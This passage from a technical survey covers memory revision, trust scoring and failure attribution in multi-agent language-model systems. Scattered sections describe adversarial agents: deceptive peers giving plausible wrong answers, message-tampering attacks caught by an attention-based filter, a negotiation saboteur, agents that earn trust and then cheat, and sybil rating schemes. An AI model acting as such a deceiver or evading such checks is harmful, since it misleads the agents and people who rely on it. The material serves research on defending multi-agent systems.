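| Order | 1 | Buy 40 servers | Planner's first estimate | Replaced |
| Order | 2 | Buy 50 servers | Load, version 1 | Needs review |

The reasons have to include exact versions. If the record listed only "the load estimate" as the reason for the order, the order would seem currently supported, even though version 2 of the estimate supports 45 servers. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) also recommends recording any checks that an earlier revision left unfinished, so that a later one can complete them.

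Old versions of a fact are worth keeping even after a correction. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on 100 cases in which new evidence replaced an old fact, with questions about both the present and the past. A system that rewrote its memories in place got 42 percent of the questions about the past right. The PACMI system, which marks records as outdated instead of overwriting them, answered all the questions about the past correctly.

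### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system uses a record of reasons to work out which claims still have support. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes the system Doyle developed in 1979. Each reason lists a conclusion, the claims the system must accept for that conclusion to follow, and the claims it must not accept. For a premise, both lists of claims are empty, so it needs no support from other claims.

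Suppose the planner has recorded these reasons:

| Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|
| Peak load needs 50 servers | January's data reflect current demand |
| Buy 50 servers | Peak load needs 50 servers |
| Buy 40 servers | The planner's first estimate, unless peak load needs 50 servers |
| Rent a second rack | Either the order for 50 servers or the fact that the old rack is failing |

The premises are January's data, the planner's first estimate and the failing rack. If the critic shows that January's data are out of date, the system makes these changes:

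1. It withdraws the premise about January's data.
2. It withdraws the claim that peak load needs 50 servers, which has no other reason.
3. It withdraws the order for 50 servers, which rested only on that claim.
4. It keeps the plan to rent a second rack, because the old rack is still failing.
5. It restores the order for 40 servers, because the exception no longer applies.

Withdrawing one claim can bring another back. The remaining reasons support ordering forty servers, though forty may still be too few. The system does not understand the claims it handles, and Doyle notes that the program using it has to specify which claims contradict each other.

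### Circular support

A claim is harder to withdraw when the conclusions drawn from it support each other in a loop. Suppose a supplier's email promises delivery in May. The planner concludes that the servers will arrive in May, and the researcher concludes that the migration will start in May. Each cites both the email and the other's conclusion. If the supplier then withdraws the email, each agent still has the other's conclusion as a reason.

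A simple rule would keep any claim that still has at least one accepted reason. Under this rule, B and C would stay accepted after the email is withdrawn because each supports the other, even though neither would have been accepted without the email.

In symbols, let 1 mean accepted and 0 mean not accepted. The simple rule requires

b = max(a, c) and c = max(a, b).

When a = 1, the only solution is b = c = 1. When a = 0, b = c = 0 is also a solution, but a system that starts from the old state stays at b = c = 1.

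Doyle's system avoids this by requiring a noncircular argument for every accepted claim. The argument must start from premises and place each claim after the claims it relies on. Without the email, B would have to come before and after C, so the system withdraws both.

Removing everything that ever depended on the email would also deal with the loop, but *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) warns that this also removes conclusions that a second, unaffected derivation still supports, such as the plan for the second rack.

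| Rule after a withdrawal | Circular pair B and C | Second rack |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a claim while any of its reasons is accepted | Both survive | Kept |
| Remove everything downstream | Both removed | Removed |
| Require a noncircular argument from a premise | Both removed | Kept |

Premises play the same role for claims as pre-trusted agents play for trust scores in EigenTrust, and they can be just as badly chosen. For example, if the planner wrongly records B as its own observation, B becomes a premise and the loop is kept.

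Some philosophers argue that beliefs don't need recorded reasons. On the coherence view, an agent may keep a belief as long as it fits the others, and should give up as few beliefs as possible when something changes. B and C fit together, so the agent could keep both. Peter Gärdenfors defended this view partly because people rarely remember their reasons and because tracking reasons takes a lot of computation. Doyle replied that updating a ranking of beliefs detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much computation. The coherence view also works poorly for agents in conversation, because they can produce agreement just by repeating one another.

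### Stale conclusions in agent memory

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when a stored conclusion has lost its support. The agents published items such as software libraries, and for each item they could either run a check or rely on the remembered result of an earlier one. In one case, a library that used a model signed with a security key had passed its check. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentioned that the key was no longer valid, but did not name the model or the library.

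Agents with a memory of separate facts published 62 percent of the items that had failed because of a dependency. The rate rose from 55 percent when the failure was one step away to 71 percent at three or more steps. Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, records the exact versions behind each result. If anything in that chain has failed or has a newer version, Tether shows the result as unsettled, and the agent checks again.

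| Memory system | Failing items published |
|---|---|
| Separate facts | 62% |
| Separate facts, with the whole memory in view | 25% |
| Mem0 | 42% |
| A-Mem | 8.9% |
| Graphiti | 8.7% |
| Tether | 0.3% |

Agents using A-Mem or Graphiti avoided most failures by rechecking most items, which removes much of the benefit of a memory. Tether needed 37 percent fewer checks than checking everything. Discarding all stored results after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32 percent more checks.

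These results depend on recording the reasons for each conclusion. Tether's writer found 99.8 percent of the dependencies when the conversation stated them alongside the results. When the dependencies came up in separate sessions, agents published between 9.4 and 22.1 percent of the failing items. Tether also withdraws a conclusion if any of its reasons fails, which suits software but would be wrong for the second rack. *Keep Your Receipts* stores a record for each derivation, so a conclusion can keep its remaining support. Processing a withdrawal in a graph of 24,381 items took at most 21 milliseconds and no calls to a language model. But the system has to store these records in advance, because running the model again cannot recover them.

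*PACMI* reports a much smaller benefit from tracing dependencies. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11 in 300 answers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model nearly always received the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences itself. The benchmark also supplied the dependencies, which an ordinary agent would have to infer. Tracing probably matters more when a correction and the conclusions it affects are too far apart for the agent to process together.

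### Corrections that agents see but do not use

Seeing a correction is often not enough. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which later news makes an old memory out of date without saying so. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that assumed it did, or made an ordinary request that depended on it. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave these shares of correct responses:

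| Test | The news changes the same fact | The news affects another fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the user still cycle to work?" | 92% | 69% |
| "Since the user cycles every day, plan the bike's maintenance" | 30% | 14% |
| "Suggest a commute for this week" | 71% | 55% |

Its overall score was 55.2 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Both models are older than today's strongest. The way a colleague phrases a request can therefore lead an agent to rely again on a claim it would reject if asked directly. But some of the errors may be reasonable caution. In one scenario, a user who lives in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a dry spell. The expected conclusion is that the user has moved, although a traveler could also have found one.

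Chao and colleagues also examined a memory system called LightMem. When new evidence arrived, it found the outdated entry in 60.5 percent of cases, but flagged only 3.3 percent of those entries as needing an update. Their own prototype identifies outdated memories as soon as new evidence arrives. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent, although its scores on ordinary requests were only 32 and 43 percent.

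Even an explicit withdrawal can fail if the memory system does not act on it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored an old policy and its replacement in five memory systems and had nine language models act on what the systems returned. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. Two systems, one of them with a nondefault setting, returned both policies and always ranked the old one first. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received only the text of the policies, without the dates or the label marking one as revoked.

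An agent can also use one part of a correction and miss another. *KEEPER* (2026) follows an agent whose memory had the wrong location and wrongly described the contents of a metal pot. An update corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, despite repeated observations that the pot was empty. The location later became wrong again, and the claim about the pot eventually dropped out of memory without being corrected. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), memory supplied the latest correct value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

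Shared memory creates more copies of a statement, and a correction must reach those too. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared agents that could read a common store with agents that could not. For one family of models, reading the store raised the number of proposed claims from 2.2 to 8.3 per test, while the number of false ones stayed at 0.5. Reading the store increased agreement with falsehoods already in it. Agents running Qwen did not show this increase.

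A claim can keep circulating after agents stop endorsing it. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four models write articles from a mixture of true and false reports over five rounds. In some runs, the articles from one round became sources for the next. By the last round, this reuse had raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points, but lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.33 points. Articles often passed the claim on by attributing it to someone else, so counting only endorsements would have made it seem to be disappearing. False reports outnumbered true ones three to one among the outside sources, so the experiment does not show what happens once the false reports stop.

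### WikiTrust and surviving text

Revisions can also be evidence about the agents that write and edit. Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, scored authors by whether later editors kept their work. Authors do not rate one another, so they cannot raise each other's scores with praise alone. The method became part of WikiTrust, software that highlighted doubtful passages in Wikipedia articles.

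One rule rewards new text that survives. For each of the next ten revisions by someone else, the author gains an amount proportional to

(share of the text still present) × (words added)^0.6 × log(1 + later editor's reputation).

A second rule covers all kinds of edits, including deletions and rearrangements, over the next three revisions. It asks whether an edit moved the article toward its later form:

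edit survival = [d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after).

Here d measures how many words differ or have moved between two versions. The result is 1 if later editors keep the whole edit and −1 if they undo it. The actual rule is more lenient toward slightly unhelpful edits, but multiplies penalties by about 19. With the published settings, if the next editor deletes a new passage, its author loses about five times as much reputation as they would have gained if that editor had kept it.

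Adler and de Alfaro chose the settings for their reputation system on the Italian Wikipedia and tested them on the French one, which had 4.8 million revisions. They compared each author's reputation before an edit with what happened to the edit afterward. Among edits by non-anonymous authors, later editors quickly undid 5.7 percent overall and 23.9 percent of those by authors with low reputations. Counting an author's previous edits instead worked almost as well, at 21.6 percent, but authors could easily inflate that count if they knew it mattered.

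Seven volunteers also rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia. They judged 66 percent of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors to be bad, compared with 16 percent of those by other authors. Editors therefore undid many good edits, for example when news articles changed. The published ratings cover only short-lived edits, so they don't measure how much of the surviving text was wrong.

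Survival is especially misleading when editors share an error. Suppose five agents maintain a page about server capacity, and four of them wrongly believe that January's data are current. The researcher writes that the company needs 50 servers, the others leave the figure alone, and the researcher's reputation rises. The critic changes it to 45, the next agent restores 50, and the critic loses several times as much reputation as it could have gained. Editors with higher reputations have more influence, so the agents that share the error gain more control over later edits.

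Requiring approval from several editors does not ensure that text is correct. *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust*, by de Alfaro, Pye and Adler, describes a later version in which text gains reputation when several different high-reputation authors revise it. Five copies of one model could count as five authors and still make the same mistake. An agent that edits one sentence also counts as approving the rest of the new text, even if it never checked the rest.

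### Trust after a self-correction

WikiTrust treats self-correction differently depending on when it happens. The system merges consecutive revisions by one author, so an immediate correction does not lower the author's reputation. If someone else edits the page before the author removes the mistake, WikiTrust can count the removed text as undone when the next editor revises the page, and lower the author's reputation, even though leaving the mistake in place might have raised it. After three further revisions, removing the mistake no longer brings this penalty.

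Other rules create different incentives:

| Rule | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| Penalize every withdrawal | Defending mistakes or changing them without notice |
| Score only the last statement | Guessing early and copying a better answer later |
| Reward every correction | Making small mistakes in order to correct them |
| Score each version for as long as it stands | Being right early and correcting mistakes quickly |

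The last rule is the most promising when the correct answer eventually becomes known. Suppose the researcher gives a false claim a probability of 90 percent for four rounds, then lowers it to 20 percent for two. The squared errors are 0.81 and 0.04, so the average is (4 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.04)/6 = 0.55. Waiting one more round would have raised the average to 0.68, and never correcting would have raised it to 0.81. Starting at 20 percent would have given 0.04, so the researcher cannot gain by making a mistake on purpose. With squared error, an agent also minimizes its expected penalty in each round by stating the probability it actually believes.

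A fair score should compare each version of a statement with the facts at the time. The library in Wang and colleagues' test passed its check before the key became invalid, so an agent that reported the pass and later withdrew it made no mistake. The score also measures only accuracy, not how many decisions relied on the old claim, and an agent can improve it by copying another agent's correction. Finding those decisions requires the record of reasons, or a replay of the conversation with the mistaken message replaced.

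Penalties for withdrawals may do little to change whether a given model admits a mistake. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that a model's internal belief in an answer guides whether it retracts that answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened this belief in Llama 3.1 8B, the model stopped right after its answer in 99 percent of cases on one set of questions, up from 74 percent. Weakening the belief lowered the share to 0.2 percent. A model that does not retract a wrong answer may therefore still believe it, rather than be protecting its score. But if two agents make equally many mistakes and only one withdraws them, a penalty for withdrawals would still send more work to the agent that leaves its mistakes in place.

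## How trust is updated over repeated encounters

Agents that meet again and again need a rule for combining the latest result with what they already think of a partner. The simplest rule is a running average:

new trust = d × old trust + (1 − d) × latest evidence.

Trust and evidence both range from 0 to 1, and d is the share of the old trust kept after each encounter. Suppose d = 0.9 and the planner trusts the researcher at 0.95. The researcher then becomes wholly unreliable, so the evidence is 0 every time. Over the next six encounters, the planner's trust falls to 0.86, 0.77, 0.69, 0.62, 0.56 and 0.505. It doesn't drop below 0.5 until the seventh, when it reaches 0.45.

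### Memory against speed

A smaller d would expose the researcher sooner, but it would also make trust in honest agents fluctuate more. Evidence from k encounters ago has a weight of (1 − d)dᵏ, and in the long run the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of (1 + d)/(1 − d) encounters. The last column of the table shows how far trust typically is from 0.8 for an agent that is right 80 percent of the time.

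| d | Encounters to fall from 0.95 to below 0.5 | Equivalent number of encounters in a plain average | Typical error in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 5.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 19 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 39 | 0.06 |

The best value depends on how often agents change, which the planner usually doesn't know. The rule also doesn't account for what is at stake, so an agent can earn trust on small jobs and then cheat on a large one. An agent that cheats in 40 percent of its dealings still has an average trust of 0.6.

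A running average also can't distinguish a stranger from an agent with a long and mixed record, since both may stand at 0.5. The beta reputation system avoids this by keeping separate counts of good and bad evidence. In the version that Sarker and colleagues used in their negotiation study, the old counts shrink by 10 percent after each game, and the new game adds one unit, divided between good and bad according to what the agent observed. Then

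trust = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2).

The two counts never add up to more than 10, so trust stays between 0.08 and 0.92. If an agent becomes wholly unreliable after a long perfect record, trust in it takes seven games to fall below 0.5. If the change comes after only three perfect games, trust starts at 0.79 and falls below 0.5 in three. The counts shrink even after a game that provides no evidence, so trust in an inactive agent drifts back toward 0.5, whereas a running average that changes only at encounters would stay the same.

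Sarker and colleagues also recalculated the trust scores from their recorded evidence with other settings. With the running average, raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of assessments that ranked the saboteur last from 85.0 to 92.2 percent, but narrowed the gap between trust in the saboteur and trust in the others from 0.33 to 0.21. With the beta system, keeping 90 percent of the old counts ranked the saboteur last in 91.0 percent of assessments, slightly better than forgetting nothing. The saboteur kept the same goal in all 20 games, so the test shows the benefit of a long memory but not its drawback when a partner changes.

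### A new model behind an old name

An operator can replace the language model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. If the researcher agent's new model is right 60 percent of the time, the planner's trust in the researcher after n encounters is on average 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.9ⁿ. After ten encounters, this average is still 0.72, and most of the excess over 0.6 comes from the old model's record.

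Resetting trust to 0.5 at every change would discard useful evidence when the change is minor. It would also let an agent escape a bad record by announcing a new version. With the beta system, the planner could instead keep all the bad evidence and a quarter of the good. Trust in an agent with a long perfect record would then fall from 0.92 to 0.78, and it would take three bad games instead of seven to bring it below 0.5.

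To do this, the planner needs information about the change, so a trust record should store the model version alongside each result, just as a record of reasons stores the exact version of each claim. Otherwise, the planner has to infer the change from a run of worse results, and d limits how quickly it can do so.

### Temporal PageRank

The planner can also use other agents' experience. PageRank and EigenTrust combine this experience into totals, so they ignore the order of interactions. MeritRank gives old ratings less weight, but it doesn't check whether one interaction could have built on another.

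*Sybil-resistant trust mechanisms in distributed systems* (Otte, 2016) proposed Temporal PageRank, which runs the random walk on a graph unrolled over time. The graph has two nodes for each interaction, one for each party. The walk moves forward from an agent's node in one interaction to that agent's next interaction. If only one party did the work in that next interaction, the walk goes to that party's node. The walk restarts at past interactions of the agent requesting the scores, and each agent's score is the sum of its nodes' scores.

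Suppose the planner has some earlier history, the researcher works for it on Monday, and the critic works for the researcher on Tuesday. When the planner requests the scores, the walk can pass from the planner to the researcher and then to the critic. The critic receives (1 − a)² of the weight on the planner's latest node, or 64 percent at a = 0.2. If the critic had instead worked for the researcher on Sunday, before the researcher had any direct or indirect dealings with the planner, a static graph would have the same arrows. But the critic would score zero, because no route forward in time leads to it from the planner.

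This defeats what Otte calls historical attacks, in which sybils invent a long history of working for one another before they approach a victim. Fake work after the first contact still counts, and some known attacks on PageRank still succeed. The score also measures contribution rather than quality. In Tribler, the anonymous file-sharing network that Otte studied, both parties sign a record of how much data each supplied, but two colluding parties can sign for data that neither sent.

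The default spreads restarts evenly over the planner's whole history, so the latest interaction matters less as that history grows, as in an average that weights all past interactions equally. Otte shows that this prevents a newcomer from overtaking established agents based on one agent's report, which blocks the attack behind Seuken and Parkes's impossibility result. Sending more restarts to recent interactions would make the scores respond faster but weaken this protection.

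Otte compared PageRank and Temporal PageRank on about five weeks of Tribler records covering 917 identities. Except in the top 1 percent, the highest-ranked groups under the two methods typically shared more than 70 percent of their members. Otte had no reason to suspect attacks in these data, so the comparison suggests that using the order of interactions changes the rankings little when there are no attacks. It does not show that using the order stops attackers in practice. The computation took at most 12 seconds, but this time grows with the number of interactions, which keeps rising in a long-running system even if no new agents join.

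### When trust shapes its own evidence

These rules don't account for the effect of trust scores on evidence. An agent's score often determines whether anyone consults it, and so whether any new evidence about it arrives.

Suppose the planner uses d = 0.7 and stops consulting any agent whose trust falls below 0.5. Two failures in a row multiply trust by 0.7² = 0.49, so they always bring it below 0.5. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time will fail twice in a row within 30 encounters on average. The planner will therefore eventually drop every imperfect agent, and it will never collect the evidence that would show its mistake. Sending an occasional job to low-scoring agents, as the EigenTrust simulations did for peers with no score, gives them a chance to regain trust.

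The problem is worse if agents judge one another by agreement with the group. Suppose X has a trust score of 0.9, and Y and Z have 0.4 each. The group adopts the answer with the most total trust behind it and raises the trust of every agent that gave it. X has more trust than Y and Z combined, so the group always adopts its answer and its evidence is always 1. Suppose also that X is right half the time and the others 80 percent of the time, independently, on questions where wrong answers rarely match. Y and Z then each agree with X only when both are right, in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent of cases. With a long memory, X's trust climbs toward 1 while the others stay near 0.4, although X is the least accurate. If someone checked the answers, X would fall toward 0.5 and the others would rise toward 0.8.

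Influence can also change how much an agent trusts its own opinions. In the psychological theory of reflected appraisal, people who had more influence on one issue give more weight to their own opinions on the next. Earlier mathematical versions assumed that people know their own influence, or social power, although calculating it requires knowing how stubborn everyone is and how much weight they give each other's opinions. *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (Tian, Fontan and colleagues, 2025) shows how each agent can estimate its own social power from local information.

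Let a(i) be agent i's stubbornness, W(j, i) the weight that agent j gives to i's opinion, and p(i) agent i's estimate of its own influence weight. In each round, agent i calculates

p(i) = a(i) × [1/n + Σⱼ W(j, i) p(j) (1 − a(j))/a(j)].

To estimate its influence weight, an agent needs to know only how stubborn its listeners are, how much they listen to it, and their current estimates of their own weights. With fixed listening weights, the estimates converge to the true influence weights from any starting guesses, as long as every agent is at least somewhat stubborn. If all agents are equally stubborn, the formula is the PageRank equation with a uniform restart. In the server example with a = 0.2, if all three agents start with an estimate of 1, their estimates initially add up to 3 instead of 1, but the excess shrinks by a fifth each round as the estimates approach the true weights.

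Reflected appraisal adds a feedback loop: each agent uses its latest estimate as the weight on its own opinion and shrinks its other listening weights to make room. The result is a PageRank whose links change with the scores. For the three agents it settles here:

| | Planner | Researcher | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed listening weights | 0.384 | 0.396 | 0.220 |
| With reflected appraisal | 0.377 | 0.434 | 0.189 |

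The researcher's small lead grows, and the critic falls further behind, although nothing has shown that the researcher is more accurate. The researcher now also gives 43 percent of its listening weight to itself, which makes it harder to correct.

Tian and colleagues prove that exactly one such balance exists among influence weights that add up to 1, but the estimates may not always reach it. For three equally stubborn agents, their theorem guarantees convergence only at a stubbornness of about 0.45 or more, although the example converges at 0.2. If everyone else exchanges influence only with one completely stubborn agent, extreme starting estimates can grow without limit. These results are mathematical and involve no language-model agents. The agents learn how much influence they have, but the model includes no correct answer for judging whether they deserve it.

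### Learning reliability from past answers

A language model can also read a partner's history directly instead of receiving a score. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models use such a history. They showed small models two peers' answers to five earlier questions, followed by the peers' answers to a new one. One peer had always been right and the other always wrong. After training that rewarded correct final answers, the models reached 84 to 87 percent accuracy when they could read the peers' reasoning.

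The researchers then swapped the peers' roles on the new question only. A model that relied on the history should have adopted the formerly reliable peer's wrong answer, but accuracy changed by only −5 to +3 percentage points. The models had been evaluating the current answers and mostly ignoring the history. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to between 20 and 49 percent.

Epistemic Context Learning separates judging peers from answering the question. The model first reads only the history, describes each peer and names the most reliable one. It then receives the new question and the peers' answers, with its own description of the peers in place of the history. Training rewards the model for naming the right peer in the first step and for answering correctly in the second. Without the separation, rewarding it for naming the right peer lowered accuracy in mathematics from 73 to 62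 percent when the model saw only the peers' answers, because it learned to guess which peer to name from the current answers.

The main tests used four peers. In the ordinary condition, one was a strong model and three were weak. In the deceptive condition, one peer was always right and the other three gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The table gives accuracy on graduate-level science questions when the models saw only the peers' final answers. Qwen3-4B had special training, and the other models received only instructions.

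| Model | Ordinary peers, without / with the method | Deceptive peers, without / with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% / 70.0% | 47.5% / 67.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% / 95.0% | 92.5% / 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% / 85.0% | 87.5% / 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% / 85.0% | 90.0% / 100% |

The test had only 40 questions, so each is worth 2.5 points, and most differences for the large models amount to two to four questions. The strong peer in the ordinary condition was Gemini 3 Flash, which may be why the Gemini models gained nothing there.

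When Zhou and colleagues repeated the role swap with the new method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40 percent. The drop shows that the model now relied on the history and would follow a trusted peer that had become unreliable. They acknowledge this risk and leave changes in reliability to future work.

During training, the researchers know which peer is reliable and supply the ground truth. In use, the history contains past questions and the peers' answers but not the correct answers, so the model has to judge the peers' answers itself. If it can't, it may rely on signals such as agreement among peers, which is misleading when they share an error.

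### Judging the message instead of the sender

Scoring each message separately can detect a formerly reliable agent's first bad message. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, compute such scores from attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier piece of text. They collected more than 20,000 messages, most of which broke exactly one of six standards: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, lack of bias, clarity and language quality. A model reads each message, and the method records how much attention each attention head gives the message, averaged over layers. Six simple classifiers then use these averages to estimate how likely the message is to break each standard.

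The system blocks a message if any estimate exceeds a threshold. In teams of Llama 3.1 8B agents under four kinds of attack, it caught 77 to 90 percent of malicious messages. Asking GPT-4o to rate the messages, or measuring how improbable their wording was, caught 43 to 68 percent. The system also blocked 7 to 10 percent of messages when there was no attack, and the teams' error rate rose by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. Against an attacker that intercepted and altered messages among fully connected agents, the system cut the attack's success rate on physics questions from 94.6 to 23.5 percent.

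He and colleagues also keep a record for each agent and remove any agent with more than 80 percent of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. This rule caught every malicious agent and no honest one. However, these attackers misbehaved all the time. If the system catches 85 percent of bad messages and wrongly flags 7 percent of good ones, an agent that misbehaves half the time has 46 percent of its messages flagged and will almost never be removed. An agent with a clean record that sends one message per query could also misbehave for at least 16 queries before being removed, although the message filter would stop most of the damage.

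The method's ground truth comes from labeled examples, some taken from existing collections of facts and stereotypes and others written by GPT-4o for the remaining standards. When the factual score is uncertain, a separate model checks the claim with a web search. Without that search, the method can recognize messages that resemble its labeled violations, but it may miss a fluent, relevant falsehood on a new subject.

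### The trust–agreement gap

In the negotiation study, agents identified the saboteur, but without guidance on using their scores, they did not reach significantly more agreements. Each game covered five issues with four options each. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the saboteur could not block one alone. Every game had 7 to 10 possible deals that met all four honest agents' minimum requirements, and the agents had up to 15 rounds to find one.

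The agents assessed one another using the beta system, a fixed rubric of five behaviors, or criteria they chose themselves. In the main setting, which had two hard bargainers and two agents that were more flexible, they ranked the saboteur last in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments by the fifth game.

Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the highest agreement rate that any instruction could produce from the same trust scores, minus the rate the agents achieve. Nobody can test every instruction, but if one instruction raises the agreement rate, the gap is at least as large as that increase. They therefore gave agents with guidance the scores that agents without guidance had formed. The table shows agreement rates for Grok 4.1 Fast in groups with one hard bargainer. Without trust scores, the rate was 45.5 percent.

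| How agents assess trust | Scores alone | Same scores, with guidance | Guidance throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta system | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Fixed rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from using the same scores better. Guidance with random scores gave 55.5 percent, which was not significantly better than no trust, so the content of the scores mattered too. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok when it chose its own criteria, but guidance hardly changed its agreement rate.

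In the main setting, about 90 percent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores included a proposal that met every honest agent's minimum but failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected it. For Grok, the figure was up to 48 percent. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized in only 0.8 percent of cases that the saboteur's certain rejection made its own vote decisive. To use trust well, an agent has to work out how its partner's unreliability should affect its own choice.

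The researchers knew who the saboteur was, but the agents had only public statements and votes to go on, and they could read the same behavior in opposite ways. When Grok agents chose their own criteria and had guidance, hard bargainers trusted the saboteur at 0.56 on average and flexible agents at 0.31. The hard bargainers often took its steady refusals as a sign of reliability. The beta system and the rubric mostly removed this difference by fixing what counted as evidence. (The same named agents always played the same roles, so the difference may not come from the roles alone.)

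### Public reputation registries

In the laboratory, researchers know which agents are reliable and make sure that they meet repeatedly, but public registries offer neither advantage. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a protocol that records agents' identities and ratings on public blockchains. They collected its records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in January and February 2026 until May 13.

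| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the sybils' | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

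An average of two ratings is too few for any of the update rules in this section. If trust starts at 0.5 and d = 0.9, two perfect results raise it only to 0.595.

The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can create another blockchain address and rate it from there. Reviewers don't have to prove that they ever dealt with the agent. Ratings come from addresses rather than registered agents, so anyone looking for agents that praise each other must first work out who controls which address. The design includes a third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, which could provide some ground truth, but nobody had put it into operation on these blockchains at the time of the study.

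Each identity is also a token that its owner can transfer. Ratings are tied to the token's number, so a buyer takes over the seller's reputation. Transfers are common and not always suspicious. An account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses, apparently to distribute them to users. A transfer clears the payment address, which gives a partner who checks it one public sign that the agent behind the identity may have changed.

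The registry's default score is a plain average with no decay, and ratings can be almost any size. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this but make the score slow to change. If the agent then became useless, its first rating of zero would lower the average by only 0.06 points, and it would take more than 1,500 such ratings to bring the score below 50.

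## Measuring influence by replaying a conversation

Counterfactual replay tests influence directly by changing or removing one message, running the conversation again from that point, and comparing the outcomes. Trust scores, by contrast, record how agents rate one another, and influence weights from a fitted model are no more reliable than the model.

### A causal question without a loop

In the server conversation's interaction graph, the planner and the researcher influence each other. Asking which of them caused the final figure is circular, because changing the planner's opinion changes the researcher's, which changes the planner's again.

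The time-unrolled graph makes it possible to ask how a single message affected the agents' decision. Suppose the researcher reports in message 2 that peak load needs 50 servers. Changing that message can affect only messages 3 to 6, so there is a definite answer to what the agents would have decided if it had said 45. Because language models choose their words partly at random, that answer is a distribution of outcomes.

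*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes every run, whether a chain, a branching team or a loop, as a series of points at which one agent reads some text and writes one message. A replay is exact, apart from random variation, if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the conversation, including tool results, memory contents and who speaks next. The replay can also redraw a truly random event, which adds noise but no bias. If it can neither restore nor redraw something that affects the rest of the conversation, the replay is not guaranteed to be exact in this sense.

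### What a transcript can show

Replays take time and money, so developers often ask a language model to read the transcript of a failed run and name the cause, a task known as failure attribution. The goal is to find the decisive error, which *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure. The model has to guess whether a correction would have done so, because the corrected run never took place.

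The guesses are often wrong. In the Who&When benchmark, human annotators marked the decisive error in 184 failed runs. According to *DeFA* (2026), models that read these transcripts step by step identified the right agent in 41 to 47 percent of runs and the exact step in 22 to 27 percent. *ReCast* (2026) reports 11 to 32 percent for three recent models on Who&When and a second benchmark. Accuracy falls as transcripts get longer, and Wang and colleagues cite about 15 percent for transcripts of 10 steps and nearly zero for those approaching 100.

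Part of the problem is that some of the labels are uncertain. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the labeled step uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones.

DoVer tests a diagnosis of a failed run by editing the suspected instruction or plan and rerunning from that point. This turned 18 to 28 percent of failures into successes on two sets of general tasks, and 49 percent on a set of math problems. Several edits could each repair the same failure, so a run may have no single decisive error. A repair supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because a helpful enough instruction could fix a run that went wrong somewhere else.

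A high score may just reflect a pattern in the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failed customer-service runs. They replayed the database changes and found that only 66 runs contained an action that made the correct result unreachable. In most of the others, the agent gave up, and the label marks that point. A rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. On the failures with a confirmed decisive action, it did little better than chance.

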